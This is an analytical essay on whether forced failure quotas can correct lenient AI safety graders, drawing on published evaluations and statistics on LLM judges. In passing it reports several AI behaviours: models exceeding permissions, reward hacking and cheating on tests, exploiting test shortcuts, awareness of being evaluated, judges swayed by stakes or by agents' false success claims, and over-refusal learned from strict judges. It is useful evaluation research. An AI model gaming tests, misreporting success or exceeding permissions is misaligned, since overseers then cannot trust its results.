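# Failure quotas as a remedy for lenient AI safety evaluations

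## What a failure quota is and where leniency enters an evaluation

A failure quota is a rule that requires a grader to fail a set share of the outputs under review, whatever their quality. In AI safety, the outputs are the answers and actions of the model being tested. The grader is a person or, very often, a second AI model following written instructions, called an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model). The rule is meant to counter leniency bias, a grader's tendency to pass outputs that should fail.

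Some firms have used similar rules, making managers put a fixed share of their staff in the bottom category, and some universities grade on a curve, so only a limited number of students can get an A. A rule that fixes or limits the share of people or items that may receive each rating is called a forced distribution.

Lenient grading matters because safety evaluations inform decisions about models. The AI developer Anthropic uses them to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to deploy with it, and what the next round of safety training should work on, according to its *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026). When the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of tests somebody built.

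### From a test prompt to a decision

The testing of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in autumn 2026 is a good example because the dates and outcome are public. SecureBio, an outside evaluator that works on biological risks, got access to the unreleased model on October 26, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In one test set, the testers asked the model for help evading biosecurity screening and checked whether it refused.

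SecureBio tested the model in several configurations because it has two layers of protection: refusals trained into the model itself, and separate classifiers that catch dangerous requests. With the classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused, while variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated configurations on November 6. The updated variant, which OpenAI supplied after hearing about the missing refusals, refused every request in the set. OpenAI released the model publicly on November 17.

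In a safety evaluation, a model responds to prompts, a grader passes or fails each output, and someone divides the number of fails by the number of outputs and bases a decision on the result. Developers publish these rates and use them to compare models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond what it had permission to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. Readers of such figures want the true failure rate, which is the share of outputs that actually break the standard, but the evaluation provides the share that the grader marked as failing.

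A flat refusal is easy to grade, but many other responses are not. When someone asks about the right dose of a drug, a model can go wrong by giving dangerous advice or by withholding advice it should have given. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers who study how AI affects its users, recommends counting both as failures and defining the line between pass and fail precisely. When that line is vague, graders fall back on their own habits to decide what passes.

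### Three places for leniency

An evaluation can make a model look safer than it is if the tests are too easy, the testers don't try hard enough to provoke a failure, or the verdicts are too lenient.

Easy tests are the simplest case. Anthropic lists "saturation" among the common faults of evaluations, meaning that the questions are so easy that the leading models get nearly the same scores. A test can also become easy through use. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist interpreted the safety report on Anthropic's Claude 4 as describing a process in which the developer runs the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and uses the results to guide the training. The writer also inferred that the developer releases a snapshot once it passes enough of the tests, though the report does not state this. If so, any released model will have passed,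 and its pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

A model that can tell a test from real use may also behave better in the test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment in which the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs of awareness that this was an alignment evaluation.

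Too little effort is a different fault. The same test can give very different results depending on how hard the tester tries. Suppose an attack on a model's safeguards works once in fifty tries. A tester who tries once will most likely report that the safeguards held. A tester who tries a hundred times will get through with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, if the tries are independent. Real evaluations show large differences too. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Britain's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget in a test of hacking skill from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Performance improved by up to 59%, according to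 OpenAI, and was still rising at the highest budget. Both tests measure dangerous abilities, where a low score is reassuring, so stopping early makes the model look safer than it is.

Generous verdicts are the last way leniency enters an evaluation. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) gives a plausible mechanism from code grading. AI judges gave too much credit for tidy structure, conventional names and helpful comments, and too little weight to defects that can be found only by thinking through how the code will run. The paper stresses that these errors consistently run in one direction and are not noise. Most of the AI judges in *OSReward* (2026) also leaned toward generous verdicts.

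A generous verdict can also make a model look more dangerous. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. According to OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours without them. Because a pass in these tests counted as evidence of capability, the undeserved passes had overstated what the model could do. Correcting for leniency therefore requires knowing whether it makes a model look safer or more dangerous in the test at hand.

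A quota on verdicts directly changes only the verdicts. If a hundred prompts are so mild that the model handles them all properly, requiring ten failures produces ten wrong verdicts without making the prompts any harder. A tester who knows about the quota might write harder prompts to meet it, but only if the same person controls both the prompts and the verdicts.

### Thresholds and discrimination

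In an invented example, a grader scores 100 outputs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Twenty of the outputs actually break the standard, and the other 80 meet it.

| Score | Outputs that really fail | Outputs that are really sound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 4 | 3 | 30 |
| 5 | 1 | 34 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

The threshold is the lowest score that passes. Suppose it is set at 3 for the outputs in the table. The grader then fails 15 outputs, 11 of them correctly. The other 4 are false fails, which are sound outputs marked as failing. Another 9 outputs should fail but score 3 or more, so they are false passes. The reported failure rate is 15% and the true rate is 20%, so the grader is somewhat lenient.

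If the line moves so that only a 4 or a 5 passes, false passes drop from 9 to 4, but false fails rise from 4 to 16, and the reported rate is 32%. The grader has become stricter but no better at telling good outputs from bad.

That ability is called discrimination, and it is how well a grader's scores separate failing outputs from sound ones, regardless of the threshold. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen sound output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and random scoring gives 0.5. For the table, the measure is 0.86 at every threshold, because moving the threshold doesn't change the scores. A grader with better discrimination might catch 16 of the 20 failing outputs while still failing only 4 sound ones, which no threshold in this table achieves.

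Real graders show both kinds of fault. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) describes a pass/fail verdict based on five separate scores of 1 to 5. One of its five AI judges, Gemma-4-31B, gave higher average scores than the other four on all five measures. If Gemma still ranks the outputs roughly correctly, a stricter threshold would fix most of the problem. Grok 4.3 was one of five judges in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), a test of answers about Arabic culture and language. Its scores were on average only 2 percentage points more generous than those of human experts. But on individual answers it missed the experts' score by 13 points on average, the worst result of the five judges, because it was sometimes far too generous and sometimes far too harsh. Since a grader like this has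 almost no overall leniency to correct, shifting its threshold would mostly replace one set of mistakes with another.

A failure quota is a way of setting the threshold. It moves the line until the required number of outputs falls below it.

### Forms of the rule

"Fail 10% of the outputs" can set either an exact share or a minimum. An exact share can make grading more lenient, because a grader who judges 30% of the outputs to be failing would have to pass two thirds of those outputs. A minimum affects only graders who would otherwise fail fewer than 10%, so the same grader could still fail 30%. A softer rule caps top marks, for example by allowing no more than a third of the outputs to score a 5. The cap lowers scores at the top of the scale without requiring any output to fail, and it changes a verdict only if the pass threshold is close to the top.

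The period a quota covers also matters. A 10% quota on every batch of 50 outputs requires five fails from each batch, even if every output in it is good. If the same quota applies over a year, a grader can pass all of a good batch and fail more outputs in a bad one, but may also grade too harshly in December to make up for being lenient in spring.

How a failure quota works depends on who applies it. A human evaluator can keep a running count of failures. An AI grader usually grades one output at a time and has no record of how many it has failed, so someone has to sort its scores afterwards and fail the lowest. For a red team, the people or AI systems whose job is to make a model fail, a quota is a target number of failures to find. This target mainly affects how hard the team searches, and it affects verdicts only if the team also judges what it finds.

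These variants rest on the difference between absolute and relative standards. An absolute standard compares an output with a fixed criterion, such as "gives no usable help with evading biosecurity screening", while a relative standard compares it with the other outputs in its batch. An exact quota turns an absolute standard into a relative one, so the same answer can pass in a weak batch and fail in a strong one.

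A relative standard is enough for someone who only wants to know which of two models is safer, provided the grader is equally lenient to both. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven AI judges and two simple text-matching rules on nine models' answers to trivia questions. The paper points out that a judge can resemble a very strict teacher who marks everyone down but still ranks the class correctly. One of the matching rules, which checked only whether a reference answer appeared in the response, ranked the nine models almost exactly as humans did (a rank correlation of 0.99), although its individual verdicts agreed with the humans' much less closely than the best judges' did.

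Deciding whether to release a model requires knowing its failure rate as well as how it ranks against other models. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) proposes treating evaluations as experiments and asking what each one measured and what claims that supports. If an exact quota is applied to each model separately, the reported failure rate is simply the quota. Under a 10% quota, OpenAI's two models, at 48% and 0%, would both have been reported at 10%. Pooling their outputs into one batch would preserve the comparison, since most of the fails would come from the worse model, but the quota would still determine the overall rate.

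### The case for a quota

The best argument for a failure quota is that leniency biases grades in one direction. If nearly all graders err towards "pass", pushing them all towards "fail" might do some good on average, even if nobody knows which grades are wrong. There would be little reason to do this if graders erred at random.

A quota is also a very cheap way to push against leniency, because someone only has to count the failures, without knowing which verdicts are correct. Measuring a grader's leniency normally means comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, as Anthropic asks of anyone building a wellbeing evaluation. Experts' time is expensive, and few people can correctly judge some questions, such as whether a laboratory protocol would actually work.

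The last advantage of a quota is that it eases the pressure on individual graders. A fail can hold up a launch or annoy a client, and the grader has to defend it. Evaluators feel this pressure more if they depend on the company they assess. Under a quota, some outputs had to fail anyway, so graders can refer objections to whoever made the rule. Even AI graders, which have no careers to protect, seem to respond to stakes. The three judge models in *Context Over Content* (2026) became a few percentage points more lenient when their prompts stated that the verdict would have consequences.

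All this also depends on the true failure rate being at least as high as the quota. To check that, evaluators would need the expert labels that a quota lets them avoid collecting.

No laboratory or outside evaluator seems to have announced that it uses a failure quota. OpenAI asks third-party evaluators to push models harder, have humans review samples and disclose how they got their results. Anthropic asks for clear criteria and for graders that have been checked for agreement with experts. Neither suggests fixing the share of fails. Some company may well have tried a quota internally, since published guidance is weak evidence about private practice. For now, the idea is borrowed from personnel management and education, where similar rules have been used.

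## What a fixed failure share does to the errors

If 20 of 1,000 outputs deserve to fail, a grader who never makes a mistake fails only those 20. A 5% quota forces the same grader to fail 50, including 30 sound outputs. If 80 outputs deserve to fail, the quota forces the grader to pass 30 of them. A more skilled grader couldn't avoid these errors, because this one already judges every output correctly.

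### Errors that no grader can avoid

Call the number of outputs N, the true failure rate p and the quota q. Then pN outputs really fail, and the grader marks qN as failing. Each of those qN verdicts is either a correct catch or a false fail. The correct catches number pN minus the false passes. So qN = pN − false passes + false fails, or:

false fails − false passes = (q − p)N

This holds for every grader, however accurate. When q is larger than p, the grader must wrongly fail at least (q − p)N outputs, and it reaches that minimum only by catching every real failure. Since there are (1 − p)N sound outputs, it wrongly fails at least (q − p)/(1 − p) of them. When q is smaller than p, it wrongly passes at least (p − q)/p of the failing outputs. In the opening example, these minimums are about 3% of the sound outputs in the first case and 37.5% of the failing outputs in the second, although both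 come to 30 outputs.

The first of these formulas also appears in work on AI judges. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used judges' verdicts to train small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". They point out that if a share ρ of the answers is right and a judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least max(0, 1 − A/ρ) of the right ones, regardless of its knowledge. In this section's terms, A is 1 − q and ρ is 1 − p, so 1 − A/ρ becomes 1 − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p)/(1 − p).

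Yue and Vance also measured how close real judges come to this minimum. The judge Qwen3.5-9B graded answers from Llama-3.1-8B, about 83% of which were right. At its default threshold the judge accepted 80% of all answers, so it had to reject at least 3% of the right ones. It rejected 13% of them and accepted 49% of the wrong ones. They then raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 37% of all answers, which raised the minimum to 56%. The judge rejected 56% of the right answers and accepted just 2% of the wrong ones. Almost all the wrongful rejections at this threshold were therefore due to the low acceptance rate, and a far better judge with the same rate would have rejected nearly as many right answers.

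To become this strict, three of the four judges had to reject any answer they rated less than 97% to 99.8% likely to be right, depending on the judge. They were mostly rejecting answers they rated as probably correct. A quota set well above the true failure rate forces any competent grader to do the same.

The formula gives the number of forced errors but not which outputs they affect. The errors can cluster on one topic, whereas a reader could perhaps treat evenly spread errors as background noise. At the strict setting, the Qwen judge rejected eleven of Llama's twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic. In a safety evaluation, forced fails could likewise fall mostly on one subject, such as medicine doses, and make a model look bad at something it handles well.

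### Two models with published failure rates

Gray Swan, an AI safety company, attacks models with prompts designed to get help with chemical weapons and publishes the chance that a single attempt succeeds in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026 this was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Suppose these are the true failure rates, and a perfect grader reviews 1,000 outputs from each model under an exact quota of 5%.

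| | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that really fail | 14 | 57 |
| Outputs marked as failing | 50 | 50 |
| False fails | 36 | 0 |
| False passes | 0 | 7 |
| Reported failure rate | 5% | 5% |

One model fails four times as often as the other, but the two reports are identical. Some of the individual verdicts are also wrong. An engineer who read the 50 GPT-6.2 Astra outputs marked as failing to find what needed fixing would find nothing wrong with 36 of them. Gemini 4 Neon has only 7 false passes, but each is a successful attempt to get help with chemical weapons, and together they make up 12% of the model's real failures.

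Changing the form of the quota helps somewhat. If 5% is only a minimum, the grader can fail all 57 of Gemini 4 Neon's bad outputs, and the reported failure rates are 5% and 5.7%. That removes the false passes but makes the two models look almost equally safe. Alternatively, the grader could pool all 2,000 outputs and fail 100 of them. It would catch all 71 real failures but would also have to fail 29 sound outputs to meet the quota. If those came evenly from both models, the reported rates would be about 2.9% and 7.1%. The ranking would still be correct, but the worse model would seem to fail about two and a half times as often as the other, when it actually fails about four times as often.

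A better quota could solve this for one model on one test, but failure rates differ a lot between tests, even for the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate is 2.9% on Gray Swan's biological weapons test and 0.8% on its test of reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. Rates differ far more between models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases on the same reward hacking test. An exact 5% quota on that test would fail 50 of every 1,000 runs. It would pass at least 578 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's 628 cheating runs, and at least 42 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 50 fails would be false. Each model and test would need its own quota, and to set it, the evaluators would need to know the failure rate they are trying to measure.

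### A grader that makes mistakes

Nobody proposes quotas for perfect graders. The proposal is aimed at lenient ones, and they can get something out of it.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs really fail. A grader scores each output by how suspicious it looks and fails everything above a threshold. The scores of sound outputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of failing outputs follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 1.5. The curves overlap, so some failing outputs look harmless and some sound ones look suspicious. The grader's discrimination is 0.86, the same as in the earlier table of scores from 1 to 5.

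A lenient grader might set the threshold at 2.5. It would then catch about 16 of the 100 real failures and wrongly fail about 6 of the 900 sound outputs, so it would report a failure rate of about 2% when the true rate is 10%. That threshold is too high, because an output that scores just under 2.5 passes even though it has about a 60% chance of being a real failure.

Under a 10% quota, the grader has to lower its threshold to about 1.57 to fail 100 outputs. It then catches about 47 real failures, three times as many as before, and wrongly fails about 53 sound outputs. The reported failure rate now equals the true rate.

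Discrimination is still 0.86, but fewer than half of the fails are now correct, down from about three quarters before the quota. The number of wrong verdicts has risen from 90 to just over 105, which is more than the 100 a grader would get wrong by passing everything.

That comparison is a bit unfair to the quota because it counts both kinds of error equally. The quota caught 31 more failures but produced 47 more false fails, or about 1.5 for each extra catch. That is an excellent trade if the failing outputs contain help with a chemical weapon and a false fail takes a few minutes of an expert's time, but a poor one if each false fail delays a release or leads the developer to train the model to refuse harmless requests.

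The number of false fails per real failure caught also rises as the threshold falls. An output right at the quota's threshold has only about a 27% chance of being a real failure, so lowering the threshold slightly further would add nearly three false fails for each real failure caught. Someone who knew how much harm each kind of error does could use that to decide where to set the threshold. Under a quota, the threshold depends on a failure share chosen in advance, so it may be too high or too low.

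In this example the quota also equaled the true failure rate. When q equals p, the formula above gives equal numbers of false fails and false passes, so the errors cancel in the total and the reported rate is correct however bad the individual verdicts are. Even a grader who picked 100 outputs at random would report 10%, while catching only about 10 of the 100 real failures. An accurate total under a well-chosen quota is therefore no evidence that the grader can tell failures from passes.

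The next table keeps the same grader and the same 10% quota and changes only how many of the 1,000 outputs really fail.

| Real failures | Caught | Missed | False fails | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 89 | 10% |
| 100 | 47 | 53 | 53 | 10% |
| 300 | 86 | 214 | 14 | 10% |

With 20 real failures, a perfect grader would also have made 80 false fails, so most of the 89 come from the quota. With 300 real failures, it would have missed 200. In the middle row, the quota forces no errors, so every mistake comes from the grader's weak discrimination.

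Only a better grader can reduce those errors. If the average failing output scored 3 instead of 1.5, the same 10% quota would catch about 82 of 100 failures, with 18 false fails. Averaging the scores of two graders like the original one would catch about 64, provided they made independent mistakes. AI graders may well not be independent enough. Yue and Vance found that four judges from four labs tended to reject the same correct answers.

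### What the reported rate can reveal

A biased grader without a quota still produces a failure rate that depends on the model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect responses and rejects 10% of correct ones. If incorrect responses are the ones that fail the standard, and p is the true failure rate, the reported rate is 0.7 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.6p. A true rate of 50% is then reported as 40%, and a true rate of 5% as 13%.

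This judge is three times as likely to pass a bad response as to fail a good one, so most people would call it lenient. Yet it overstates the failure rate whenever the true rate is below 25%, because there are then so many more good responses than bad ones that it wrongly fails more responses than it wrongly passes. The reported failure rate therefore doesn't reliably show whether a judge is lenient. A rule requiring judges to fail at least 10% of responses would never affect this one, since it already fails that many, even though it misses three in ten of the real failures.

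The judge's reported failure rate rises by 0.6 points for every point of the true rate, so anyone who has measured the judge's two error rates can work out the true rate with a standard statistical correction. An exact quota makes this impossible because the reported rate stays the same whatever the true rate is. The individual scores may still contain the information, but evaluators would have to keep them and publish something other than the quota.

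### Small batches

The batches so far have held 1,000 outputs. Graders often get much smaller batches, and a quota that matches the average failure rate can be wrong for most of them.

Suppose a model's true failure rate is 10%, and a grader must fail exactly two outputs in every batch of 20. If failures occur independently, the chance that a batch contains exactly two is 190 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁸, or about 29%, where 190 is the number of ways to choose two outputs from 20. About 12% of batches contain no failures, 27% contain one, and 32% contain three or more. Even a perfect grader therefore has to give at least one wrong verdict in roughly seven batches out of ten.

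This averages about one forced error per batch. Over 50 batches, a perfect grader would make about 51 mistakes in 1,000 verdicts, half of them false fails and half false passes. Applying the quota once to all 1,000 outputs would force only about 8, because the share of failures varies less by chance in a large batch.

A quota probably causes more errors in real batches than in this calculation, which assumes that failures are independent. Evaluators often group prompts by topic, and a model that mishandles one question about evading biosecurity screening is likely to mishandle the next. Some batches therefore contain six or seven failures and others none, but the grader must fail two in each. For the same reason, giving each member of a grading team a separate quota is worse than giving the whole team a shared one.

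### Dismissing the lowest-ranked every year

Firms that rank their staff and dismiss the bottom group face a related problem, because they apply the same quota every year to a workforce that is supposed to be improving. In 2005, Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated firms that dismissed and replaced a fixed share of employees every year for 30 years. According to the press release on Newswise, the average potential of the workforce rose in every scenario, and by 48% in the best one, where firms dismissed the most people and had reliable ratings. Improvement averaged about 16% a year for the first two years, then fell to 2% in year six, 1% in year ten and zero after year 20.

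*Effects of Forced Distribution Rating Systems on Workforce Productivity and Potential* (Mead and Sibbing, 2012) describes a later version of the simulation, in which every worker had a fixed level of potential drawn from a normal distribution. Each year, every worker received a rating that combined this potential with random error. The firm dismissed the 5% or 10% with the lowest ratings, and some workers left by choice. For each opening, the firm hired whichever of five applicants scored best on an imperfect selection test.

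These steps would explain why the gains shrink. In the first years, many workers at the bottom of the ranking are weak, and the typical new hire is clearly better. Once most of the weak workers have gone, the true differences between workers are smaller, but the random error in the ratings is just as large. More and more of the people at the bottom are then decent workers who had an unlucky rating, and their replacements are no better.

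Mead and Sibbing also ranked everyone in a firm of 1,110 together, whereas the 2005 simulation dismissed the poorest performers within each workgroup. Their gains were slightly larger, which is consistent with a fixed share causing more errors in small groups. But they changed other things too, such as making weak performers more likely to quit, so the larger pool may not be the whole explanation.

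The fading returns carry over to AI models if developers use failing outputs to improve the next model. If the true failure rate halves with each new model, from 8% to 4%, 2% and 1%, an exact quota of 5% requires 50 fails per 1,000 outputs. Even a perfect grader then has to pass 30 real failures from the first model. To fill the quota for the next three models, it has to fail 10, 30 and then 40 sound outputs. The reported failure rate stays at 5% throughout, though 80% of the fourth model's reported failures are sound outputs.

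A new model can improve this much on the last one. OpenAI found, in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Other parts of the analogy fail because the benefit in the simulation comes from the replacements. Dismissing a competent worker can still benefit the firm if it then hires a better one, so a relative standard may be good enough for the firm's purposes. Failing a sound output is a wrong verdict that replaces nothing. It may also do damage if a developer trains on it, since the models that Yue and Vance trained with overly strict judges learned to refuse questions they could answer correctly.

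The simulated firms also suffered no harm from continuing after the gains had stopped. Scullen asked in the press release whether the improvement was worth the cost, what the policy would do to morale and recruitment, and what a firm should do once returns had diminished. Probation is one partial answer. In the simulations in *A new hope for rank and yank*, firms that put low-ranked workers on probation before dismissing them could keep some of the gains. A safety evaluation could similarly flag the lowest-scoring outputs for a second look, without requiring that any of them fail.

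### What the arithmetic leaves open

These calculations assume that a quota changes only the threshold, but with human graders it may also change the scores. Someone who must find the five worst outputs in a hundred has to compare them closely, and might notice problems that a quick pass would miss. Mead and Sibbing cite several studies arguing that relative ratings of workers are more accurate than absolute ones, partly because raters have to look for differences between people. If a quota similarly helps graders tell good outputs from bad ones, the grader in the example would catch more than 47 failures. A tired grader who fills the last places in the quota at random would catch fewer. A quota would not improve the scores of an AI judge that rates outputs one at a time.

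The people under review may also change their behavior, which no formula for forced errors can predict. In the laboratory experiment described in *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution*, workers were generally more productive when their supervisors had to give differentiated grades.

Economic theory offers one serious argument for quotas. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) analyzes a decision-maker who relies on evidence from an interested party with private information. The paper proves that, in its setting, the decision-maker does best to commit in advance to a quota for each decision and keep to it whatever the other party reports. A developer that helps design the tests for its own model resembles the interested party. If flattering tests cannot reduce the total number of fails, the developer has less reason to choose them.

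The theorem applies only loosely to failure quotas. Its quota fixes how likely each decision is before the evidence arrives, but doesn't require two fails in every batch of 20. The best quota also depends on what the decision-maker already believes about the case, so an evaluator with no idea of the failure rate would still have to guess it. And the theorem is about making good decisions, not measuring how often a model fails.

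Whether a quota would do more good than harm in a particular evaluation therefore depends on the true failure rate, the harm done by each kind of error, and how lenient the graders already are, all of which must be measured. In the bell-curve example, a quota tripled the number of failures caught, but only because the grader had been missing 84 of every 100.

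## How lenient AI graders have been measured to be

Some AI graders are almost as lenient as the one in the bell-curve example. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labeled the feedback from six of the models, about 6,000 pieces in all. Most of the graders gave false passes to more than 75% of the invalid feedback and false fails to less than 4% of the valid feedback.

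Overall accuracy obscured this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A grader that recognized 96% of the valid feedback and 25% of the invalid feedback would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that passed everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, catching 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any grader, but it also rejected about 16% of the valid feedback. At those rates, it would fail about 19% of all feedback, more than double the share that was actually invalid.

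*OSReward* found similar leniency in a different task. Its 27 graders read records of AI agents operating a computer and decided whether each agent had completed its task. Three people labeled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled any disagreements. The graders' false passes outnumbered their false fails by three to one. This was partly because 57% of the runs were failures, which would have produced a ratio of 1.3 to one even with equal error rates. But 23 of the 27 graders also had a higher error rate on failed runs than on successful ones. Qwen3-VL-30B passed 54% of the failed runs and failed only 0.2% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.8, the most accurate grader, passed 11% of the failed runs and failed 9% of the successful ones.

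The graders seem to have relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work. Removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions changed 23% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the graders saw changed only 5–7%, no more than rerunning the same grader with some randomness. An agent that wrongly reports success can therefore easily get a pass. But the graders were about 7 percentage points less accurate without the agent's account, so ignoring it isn't a solution.

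Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that small changes, such as in the style of an answer, could raise by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful outputs that safety graders missed on the same dataset.

### Telling the grader what is at stake

*Context Over Content* tested whether graders become more lenient when they learn that their verdicts have consequences. The researchers collected 1,520 responses before any grading began, so that only the instructions differed between conditions. The set included sound answers, refusals, overtly harmful answers from existing datasets, and subtly harmful answers. For example, a sound answer to a question about household chemicals warned against dangerous mixtures, while a subtly harmful one described the same reactions as general knowledge and left out the warnings.

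Three models graded every response as safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions, for a total of 18,240 judgments. The first set did not mention consequences. The other three said, respectively, that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, and that high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The graders generally became more lenient when told the consequences of their scores. The largest drop in unsafe ratings on the two safety test sets came from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 grading subtly harmful responses. It marked 33.1% of them as unsafe when given no information about consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to deployment.

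The average effect was much smaller. The paper reports 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the grader and the message, but averaging its detailed results over both safety test sets gives only 0.3 to 2.6 points. The evidence for an effect is good on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, where the graders became more lenient in 30 of 36 comparisons and stricter in 3. It is weak on WildGuard, a collection of adversarial prompts, where they became more lenient in 16 and stricter in 13.

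The cause is unclear. A tendency to protect the model under review would explain why graders became more lenient when low scores threatened it. But all three also became more lenient, on average, after the deployment message, which gave them a reason to be stricter because a wrong pass could expose millions of people to a harmful model. The researchers suggest that training on human approval taught the models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high.

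Any extra text may also have had the same effect, since every message added a sentence labeled as important context and no condition added a sentence unrelated to stakes. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), safety graders kept most of their verdicts when they received additional context, relevant or not, and changed more of them on unfamiliar material. This fits the small average shift in *Context Over Content*, and perhaps also the larger shifts on ambiguous responses.

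The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had noticed the consequences, and found none in 4,560 judgments. They conclude that reading a grader's reasoning will not reveal this bias, but I am wary of that result.

The search terms included ordinary words such as "production" and "permanently", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. A count of zero may therefore mean that the search failed.

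The messages sometimes also reduced false fails. On HarmBench, Qwen2.5-72B failed 10% of the sound responses when the prompt mentioned no consequences and 7.3% with each of the three messages. That looks like a shift in the threshold for failing a response. A quota could offset this kind of leniency, though leaving the consequences out of the prompt would be simpler.

### Graders that reject good work

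Other studies found AI graders too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether Python programs did what their descriptions required. Each of more than 700 tasks came with a correct program and a buggy one. On the largest of the three test sets, models answering only yes or no passed 4–10% of the buggy programs and rejected 35–75% of the correct ones.

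Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for rejecting correct programs. In nearly half, the models claimed a logic error, often without giving an example that would make the program fail. In another 14%, they cited a requirement that was not in the description. But the bias was not universal. On a smaller set of classic algorithms, Mistral Small 3.1 passed 40% of the buggy programs and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

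Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, ran a similar test on 114 pairs of hardware designs written in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Each pair had one correct design and one buggy one, and Mahmud confirmed every label by simulation. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by AI code generators. Twelve graders, shown one design at a time, rejected correct designs in 325 of 1,368 reviews (24%) and passed buggy ones in 59 of 1,368 (4%). Llama 3.3 70B alone accounted for about half of those false passes.

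The other eleven graders all missed few bugs but differed greatly in how often they rejected correct designs. Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct designs and missed 3.5% of the bugs. GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of the correct designs but missed only slightly fewer bugs (1.8%).

On 42 of the designs, Mahmud found that the graders missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones, which were made by changing a single operator in correct code. Testing graders with artificial bugs may therefore make them seem less lenient than they are.

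### What decides the direction of error

The same model can be lenient on one task and strict on another. The table combines results from *OSReward* (computer tasks), Mahmud (hardware designs) and Jin and Chen (Python programs, with yes-or-no answers on their largest test set).

| Grader | Task | Bad outputs passed | Good outputs failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer tasks | 19.7% | 2.5% |
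| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Hardware designs | 2.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Computer tasks | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Hardware designs | 3.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-4o | Computer tasks | 31.0% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o | Python programs | 3.7% | 35.9% |

The graders in *Beyond Consensus* were lenient even though they were also dealing with code, so code alone doesn't make graders strict. They were judging feedback on programs, and they often accepted claims of faults that didn't exist. Jin and Chen's graders had to find faults themselves and often reported ones that weren't there. Both errors could come from believing too readily that a program has a fault, though neither study tested this. In *OSReward*, the plausible claim was usually the agent's own claim to have succeeded, and graders who believed it passed the agent.

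The way a piece of work is presented can make graders more lenient or stricter. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Each bad recommendation broke one of the user's requirements, and the graders could always see the review that proved it. They caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations, however the assistant described its work. But as that description grew longer and more detailed, the most susceptible grader went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to 96%.

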